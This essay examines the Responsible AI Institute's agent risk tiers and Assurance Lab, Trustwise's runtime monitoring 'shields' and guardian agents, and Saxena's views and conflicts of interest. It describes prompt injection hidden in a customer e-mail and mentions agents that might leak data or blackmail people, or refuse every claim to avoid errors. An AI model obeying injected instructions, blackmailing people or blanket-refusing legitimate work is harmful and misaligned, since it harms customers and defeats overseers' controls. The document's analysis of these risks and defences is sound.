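The decision support system averages below 1.5, and eight of its twelve scores are 1, but the rules rate it High because it may use medical or financial records, which gives it its only 3. Liu and colleagues intended this, arguing that no number of safe properties should cancel out one dangerous one. This is sensible for an agent with access to patient records, since having no memory doesn't make that access any safer.

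However, the average never changes the tier under Liu and colleagues' rules, although they say it helps to separate Medium from Low. Scores are whole numbers, so an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one 2 or 3, and that score already determines the tier. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy level, the tier depends only on the highest of the twelve scores.

The rules are therefore simple to apply but coarse. Of the seven typical agents, four are rated High, three Medium and none Low. A tool that only suggests the next lines of code to a programmer is rated Medium, although elsewhere in the paper the authors expect it to be Low. A self-directed agent with a total of 28 gets the same tier as the decision support system with 17.

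The transaction agent's score has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues give it 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises. But they define this type of agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, and on their scale, full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Changing the score to 3 raises the total to 17, the average to 1.42 and the tier to High. A score of 1 would fit an agent that only drafts a payment for someone else to make.

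They do call Medium "arguably the lowest" level for any customer-facing transaction agent, and say that extra powers would easily raise the level. But TrustX for Finance begins with payments, and a bank that copied the example would put a payment agent under weaker controls than the rules require.

Each tier brings its own controls:

| Tier | Examples of controls |
|--|--|
| Low | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
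| Medium | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The mistaken score would remove the outside validation for the payment agent. A second checklist, on topics such as personal data and credit decisions, adds to the recommended controls but doesn't change the tier. Coding assistants have their own, longer form, which lists 20 capabilities and 20 specific risks, such as hidden instructions in a configuration file.

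Nobody has yet shown that the tiers predict harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative, and none come from a real system. They drew up the list of coding risks using real incidents, including one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding assistant Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. But they did not check which tier each system would have received before the incident.

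They also concede that two people may score the same agent differently. A useful trial would have several assessors score the same agents independently, check how often they agree, and then track whether agents in the High tier cause more trouble.

The form describes an agent as it was on the day of the assessment. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* warns that companies tend to relax approvals and connect new tools as they grow confident, until the agent bears little resemblance to the one they assessed. The Institute recommends classifying the agent again whenever its powers change, and deciding in advance which changes require this.

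### Outside checks and the Assurance Lab

The case for voluntary checks is strongest where the law requires little. On Saxena's TEDAI panel, Jenn Kosar of PwC said that traditional audits happen after the fact and are too expensive to prevent failures. She wanted outsiders to check AI systems earlier and more often, and companies to publish what they had done. PwC sells such work, so she has a commercial interest in the idea. Natasha Allen, a lawyer on the panel, pointed out that without a requirement or incentive, the system depends on altruism.

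A badge can supply some of the missing incentive if customers ask for it. Outside review can also help inside a company. Cal Al-Dhubaib of Further, an Institute member, credits it with changing "the conversation with our board", though he said so in a testimonial on the Institute's own website. Even checking paperwork has some value, because a company that can't name the person responsible for an agent is unlikely to control it well.

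But a buyer may think the badge means the agent is safe, when the assessor has confirmed only that the agent's owner follows good procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Institute also has its own incentives. It offers TrustX to its members, so it presumably depends on money from companies it assesses, and it places most typical agents in a tier that calls for outside validation. Saxena also runs Trustwise, which sells controls for agents.

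The TrustX Assurance Lab is the Institute's most direct answer to the paperwork objection. The Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced it on November 10, 2026 as an independent, vendor-neutral environment for testing whether agents stay within defined boundaries and producing evidence that companies can use when deciding whether to deploy them. The Institute had unveiled it at its annual meeting, RAISE 2026, on October 23. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAISE 2026* lists a demonstration that day in which an agent that approves insurance claims would go through the whole TrustX process, including tests against defined risks and failures.

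This is the right kind of evidence, provided the tests cover more than the final answer. A claims agent might approve the correct amount but also send the patient's medical file to a repair shop, which only a record of every step would reveal. Testers must also measure whether the agent does its job, because it could avoid improper payments by refusing every claim.

Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt. If an agent handles 300 representative test claims without crossing a boundary, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For an insurer with 10,000 claims a month, that would mean up to about 100 failures. Real claims may also differ from the test cases, especially when someone is trying to trick the agent, and the test will miss any danger that the defined boundaries don't cover.

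The Lab is less than a month old and has no track record. Its tests could answer the paperwork objection for a specific agent doing a specific job with specific tools, if the Institute publishes its methods and failures as well as the badges, and repeats the tests when the agent changes. Badges based on a governance review, like Blackbaud's first two, are still evidence about the company.

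## Trustwise and his public views on AI risk

Saxena founded his current company, Trustwise, in 2022. It sells software that supervises AI agents as they work, whereas the Responsible AI Institute assesses how companies govern those agents. Seth Dobrin was Trustwise's chief executive in mid-2023, and Saxena held that job by the public launch in June 2024.

### From cheaper answers to supervised agents

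Trustwise launched with $4 million of seed money. Hitachi Ventures led the round, and two smaller funds, Firestreak Ventures and Grit Ventures, also invested. Gunderson Dettmer, the company's law firm, reports the same amount and lead investor in *Trustwise Announces Official Launch and $4M Seed Financing*.

Trustwise's first product, Optimize:ai, was for developers building on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes produce false information or leak private data, and they are expensive to run at scale. Optimize:ai tested a developer's application for weak points by attacking it, monitored its answers and chose which model to use for each job. Much of the saving presumably came from that choice, since easy questions don't need the most expensive model.

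Agents gave Trustwise more to check. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, which a person may still catch, but an agent's mistake can be a payment. In June 2025 Trustwise introduced Harmony AI, a set of six "shields" that work at runtime, meaning while the agent is operating. Suppose an insurer's agent reads a customer's e-mail and arranges a refund:

1. The Prompt Shield looks for instructions hidden in the e-mail, such as a line telling the agent to forward the customer's file to a stranger.
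2. The MCP Shield checks the agent's use of tools, in this case the payment system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to other programs.
3. The Compliance Shield compares the agent's behaviour with laws and standards, and the Brand Shield keeps its replies to the company's tone and permitted uses.
4. The Cost and Carbon Shields steer work to cheaper or less energy-hungry models. The Cost Shield also stops the agent from repeating itself in an endless loop.

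By January 2026 Trustwise was also promoting "Guardian Agents", which supervise other agents and can bring in a person. With an ordinary activity log, the insurer would see a bad refund only after the money had gone. Trustwise aims to catch it beforehand. Every check takes time, so it uses small language models tuned for speed, which may miss problems a larger model would detect.

Trustwise has published performance figures at each stage:

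| Company claim | June 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Lower running costs | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Lower carbon emissions | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Better detection of problems | 40% more than other vendors | 40% more than baseline systems | 20% and 40% at two customers |
| Agreement with company policy | Not given | 90–100% | 90–100% |

Trustwise's headline numbers may be best results rather than averages. In January 2026 it reported a 64 percent carbon saving across its deployments, but it gave the same figure for one healthcare platform, and a large bank saved only 20 percent. Trustwise also changed what it compared its problem detection against, from rival products in 2024 to unspecified "baseline systems" in 2025.

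Trustwise does not explain how it measures agreement with policy, which matters most for safety. If 90 percent means that nine in ten decisions follow the rules, an agent making 1,000 decisions a day would break them 100 times a day. Saxena said in the same announcement that the company was making autonomous AI "provably safe", but these figures fall far short of proving that.

The customers who spoke under their own names described trials. Paul Dongha, then at Lloyds Banking Group, cited "early experimental results" in 2024. By January 2026 he was at NatWest, where he said a proof of concept had cut costs, delays and emissions. Trustwise says other banks and healthcare organisations use its platform in daily work, but doesn't name them.

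Trustwise may have raised another $12.1 million in 2026. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did trustwise Raise?* dates the round to February 27 and lists the investors as undisclosed. No securities filing or company statement has turned up to confirm the figure. ZoomInfo's list of investors omits Allstate Strategic Ventures, which Trustwise had named as a backer that January. Allstate could be one of the undisclosed investors, or the list could be incomplete.

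Saxena was still chief executive of Trustwise in April 2026, when it hired a chief revenue officer. The company said it was entering a "rapid phase of growth" but did not mention a new funding round.

### Early views, 2017 to 2019

Saxena was once much calmer about AI in public. When he took over Watson in 2011, he stopped people from calling it "Dr. Watson" because he wanted a clear line between a person and a machine, according to the Insight Partners summary of his 2017 keynote. He expected AI to resemble JARVIS, the computer in *Iron Man* that makes suggestions, rather than HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which makes grave decisions for people.

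His main example was a system he had helped build for an asthma unit at a children's hospital in Dallas. One night it picked up a tweet forecasting heavy ragweed pollen in a suburb. It found the patients who lived there and used their medical histories to identify the children most at risk. It then suggested several responses, such as asking schools to keep those children indoors or sending preventive prescriptions to local pharmacies. The nurses decided what to do. Insight Partners reported that fewer children had asthma attacks, but gave no numbers.

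Saxena also thought there was plenty of time before superintelligence, meaning computers better than the best humans in practically every field. He put it at least 25 years away, in 2042 or later. The immediate problem, in his view, was that AI could not explain its recommendations. For example, if a patient died under a treatment plan created by a computer, nobody could call the computer to testify.

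By 2019 he was more worried about AI. He told Business Insider that people were "like children playing with bombs". The danger he described came from "invisible algorithms" rather than killer robots. These algorithms would help decide who got into a college, who got a loan or a visa, and what treatment a patient received. This was a change from the keynote, in which he described people making the decisions and AI advising them.

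Saxena feared that those with computing power and knowledge of AI would grow richer and that the resulting inequality could lead to civil unrest. He saw public anger at Silicon Valley as an early sign. Still, he called himself an "AI pragmatist", somewhere between Mark Zuckerberg's optimism and Elon Musk's alarm, and said the outcome would depend on how people applied and regulated AI.

Business Insider also reported his more speculative belief that humans were merging with AI into a new species, "homo digitalis". His evidence was that phones and pacemakers were already joining human bodies to digital systems. These examples show that people depend on devices, but not that they are becoming a new species.

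### The TEDAI panel

Saxena made his fullest recent argument while moderating the 2025 TEDAI panel, which he opened by changing the topic to "Will AI Kill Us?" PwC published the transcript in February 2026.

Saxena said companies were about to acquire a second workforce of AI agents, which would be like digital colleagues but might invent facts, leak data, run up bills or even blackmail people. He compared them to thousands of copies of Chucky, the murderous doll from the horror films, each with a knife in one hand and a credit card in the other. He had also used Chucky in 2019 to describe what badly taught AI might become, but he now thought companies were already releasing such systems.

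He concluded from this that AI "is not a security problem" but a safety problem. Security usually means keeping attackers out, whereas safety also covers harm that a system does by itself. Another panellist, Eva Nahari, chief product officer of an AI start-up, gave an example in which a homeowner tells an agent to get rid of termites cheaply and quickly, and it burns the house down. Nobody has broken into the agent, and it has done exactly what the owner asked.

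The two problems overlap in practice. An instruction hidden in an e-mail is an attack, but the agent does the damage, and Trustwise's shields are meant to deal with both. Trustwise called itself an "AI Security company" in June 2025 and an "AI Trust Management company" by October, so its marketing was moving in the same direction as Saxena's argument.

Saxena believed that "all hell is going to break loose in the next two years", meaning by late 2027, and said he had not felt this way six months earlier. He changed his mind because he had read papers in which models behaved in ways nobody had designed, though he didn't name the papers. He had also begun to call AI "alien intelligence", because nobody knew how it would develop.

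Saxena compared AI agents to cars, which manufacturers sold for decades before seat belts, airbags and crumple zones became normal. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the meantime. He said there might be only three to five years to make agents safe. He also said nobody thought about car safety until 40 years ago, but the United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. The comparison is still useful because these safety features did become normal long after cars were in mass use.

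His second comparison was with highways. In his view, cars changed society only once they had public roads, and agents similarly need trusted infrastructure on which to run and communicate. This is a fair point about agents from different companies, which need a way to identify each other and establish what the other may do. It also describes what Saxena sells, since Trustwise markets Harmony AI as a "trust layer".

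### Rules, self-regulation and the race

Saxena said that either enforcement or disaster drives safety, and that governments were stepping back from enforcement. He argued that companies therefore "need to regulate themselves more". But if he is right about what drives safety, most companies will do too little until something goes badly wrong. An audience member raised a similar objection, saying the panel was assuming corporations would behave well when they had often behaved badly. Saxena passed the question to Natasha Allen, the lawyer on the panel, who said that states, regulators and companies should all act without waiting for Washington.

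He did want something from government, and asked for three things:

- **Clear frameworks.** Government should describe "what good looks like". It need not regulate, but it should set a target.
- **Collaboration with industry.** He cited the joint research and funding that the United States arranged for semiconductors when Japan was gaining ground.
- **Open procurement.** As the biggest buyer, government should make it possible for start-ups to win contracts, and not only companies with political access.

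This was a lighter role for the state than he had suggested in 2019, when he warned of unrest if AI was not properly regulated. Procurement could make up some of the difference if agencies bought only systems that met the framework. Saxena did not propose that condition, but he asked for fairer access to contracts, from which Trustwise, as a start-up, would stand to gain.

Saxena wanted the rules for AI to depend on its use. He compared AI to chemicals, which he said need different levels of care in toothpaste, house paint and a nuclear plant. He approved of the EU AI Act's ban on certain applications.

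Rajeev Ronanki, chief executive of the healthcare payments company Lyric, argued against slowing down. He said countries are in a race whose winner will get the jobs and economic growth, so a country that holds back helps its rivals. He wanted minimal government and systems in which trust grows faster than risk. He also argued that speed should depend on the work. Hospitals must be careful when AI treats patients, he said, but healthcare administration already wastes about $1 trillion, so companies there could "go faster even if it's not entirely safe".

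The race argument is strongest for routine work, where people can find and reverse mistakes. It is weaker where one serious failure would make customers or governments stop using a system, because the faster country might then lose its lead. Ronanki's distinction between medicine and administration is also less clear than it sounds, because a patient may go without treatment if an agent wrongly refuses payment for it.

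Apart from the harm that agents might do, Saxena's greatest concern was equal access to AI. He wanted an eight-year-old girl in Nairobi to have the same access as one in New York, and recalled that many poorer countries had waited decades for electricity. He was hopeful because AI can reach people over existing networks. Those networks can deliver an app, but they don't spread the computing power and expertise that he had said in 2019 would make some people richer.

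Saxena also expected great benefits from AI, including 10 to 15 more years of life within a decade. He said his motivation was the thought of a grandchild asking why he had made money from AI but not "put the right things in place".

### His 40-hour forecast

Saxena told the TEDAI audience that systems like Anthropic's Claude could already work on a task for almost 20 hours without stopping. He cited projections that a typical agent would work for more than 40 hours by the end of 2026.

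The obvious comparison is with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is close to Saxena's figure, but METR's is a time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. This is different from how long an agent runs, since an agent might finish a week of human work in two hours, or run for 40 hours and achieve nothing.

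METR's figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that errors in the estimates of human working time could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to a 40-hour week gives a rough range of 17 to 92 hours, so the closeness of METR's figure to Saxena's may be a coincidence.

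Saxena forecast how long typical agents would run. Testing this forecast would require records of how long ordinary companies' agents work without stopping and how often they finish the job. METR's result supports his broader point that agents can take on longer work, but it cannot show whether the forecast is correct.

### Chairman and vendor

For most of the Institute's existence, its founder, Saxena, has also helped lead a company that sells AI or safeguards for it, first CognitiveScale and then Trustwise. This creates a conflict of interest, because the Institute's standards and badges can affect what companies buy.

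The clearest case is from June 2023, when the Responsible AI Institute formed a consortium on generative AI in health care. Members would test systems in a shared environment, and the Institute would give the systems a safety rating, modelled on a credit score, that covered bias, invented facts, privacy and other risks. The Institute described its ratings as "independent", but Trustwise was an industry partner in the consortium. In the announcement, Saxena spoke as the Institute's founder and chairman, and Dobrin spoke for Trustwise. The announcement did not mention that Saxena had also founded Trustwise.

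A year later Trustwise advertised that Optimize:ai followed the Institute's safety benchmarks, listing them beside the EU's AI Act and a US government framework. The company did not mention that its chief executive chaired the Institute. The two announcements gave the same press contact at a public relations firm, so the connection would have been easy to add.

Several of the same people also appear on both sides:

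| Person | With the Institute | With Trustwise |
|--|--|--|
| Paul Dongha | Chairs TrustX for Finance | Praised its products in 2024 and 2026 |
| Hatim Abdulhussein | Took part in the 2023 consortium; his organisation is a TrustX Health partner | Praised its products in 2024 and 2025 |
| Rajeev Ronanki | His company took part in the 2023 consortium | Praised its products in 2024 |

Responsible AI is a small field, and people who worry about agents may reasonably want both standards and software. But their support for Trustwise is not independent evidence for the Institute, or vice versa. Ronanki's link is also relevant to the TEDAI panel, where neither he nor Saxena mentioned it in their introductions.

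None of these documents shows the Institute giving Trustwise a badge or favouring its products. The Institute does recommend the kind of control Trustwise sells, which is a less obvious risk. Its risk classification calls for continuous monitoring of High-risk agents, which is sensible advice that also helps Trustwise's business.

Saxena disclosed both of his positions at TEDAI, and his speaker biography in Simpplr's *How to govern AI in the new agentic age* also lists them. The announcements and biographies contain no rules for keeping the roles apart, such as a requirement that he step aside from certain decisions, though the Institute's internal policies may. To be effective, such rules would have to cover assessments of Trustwise's competitors, the choice of recommended controls, and any badge for Trustwise itself.
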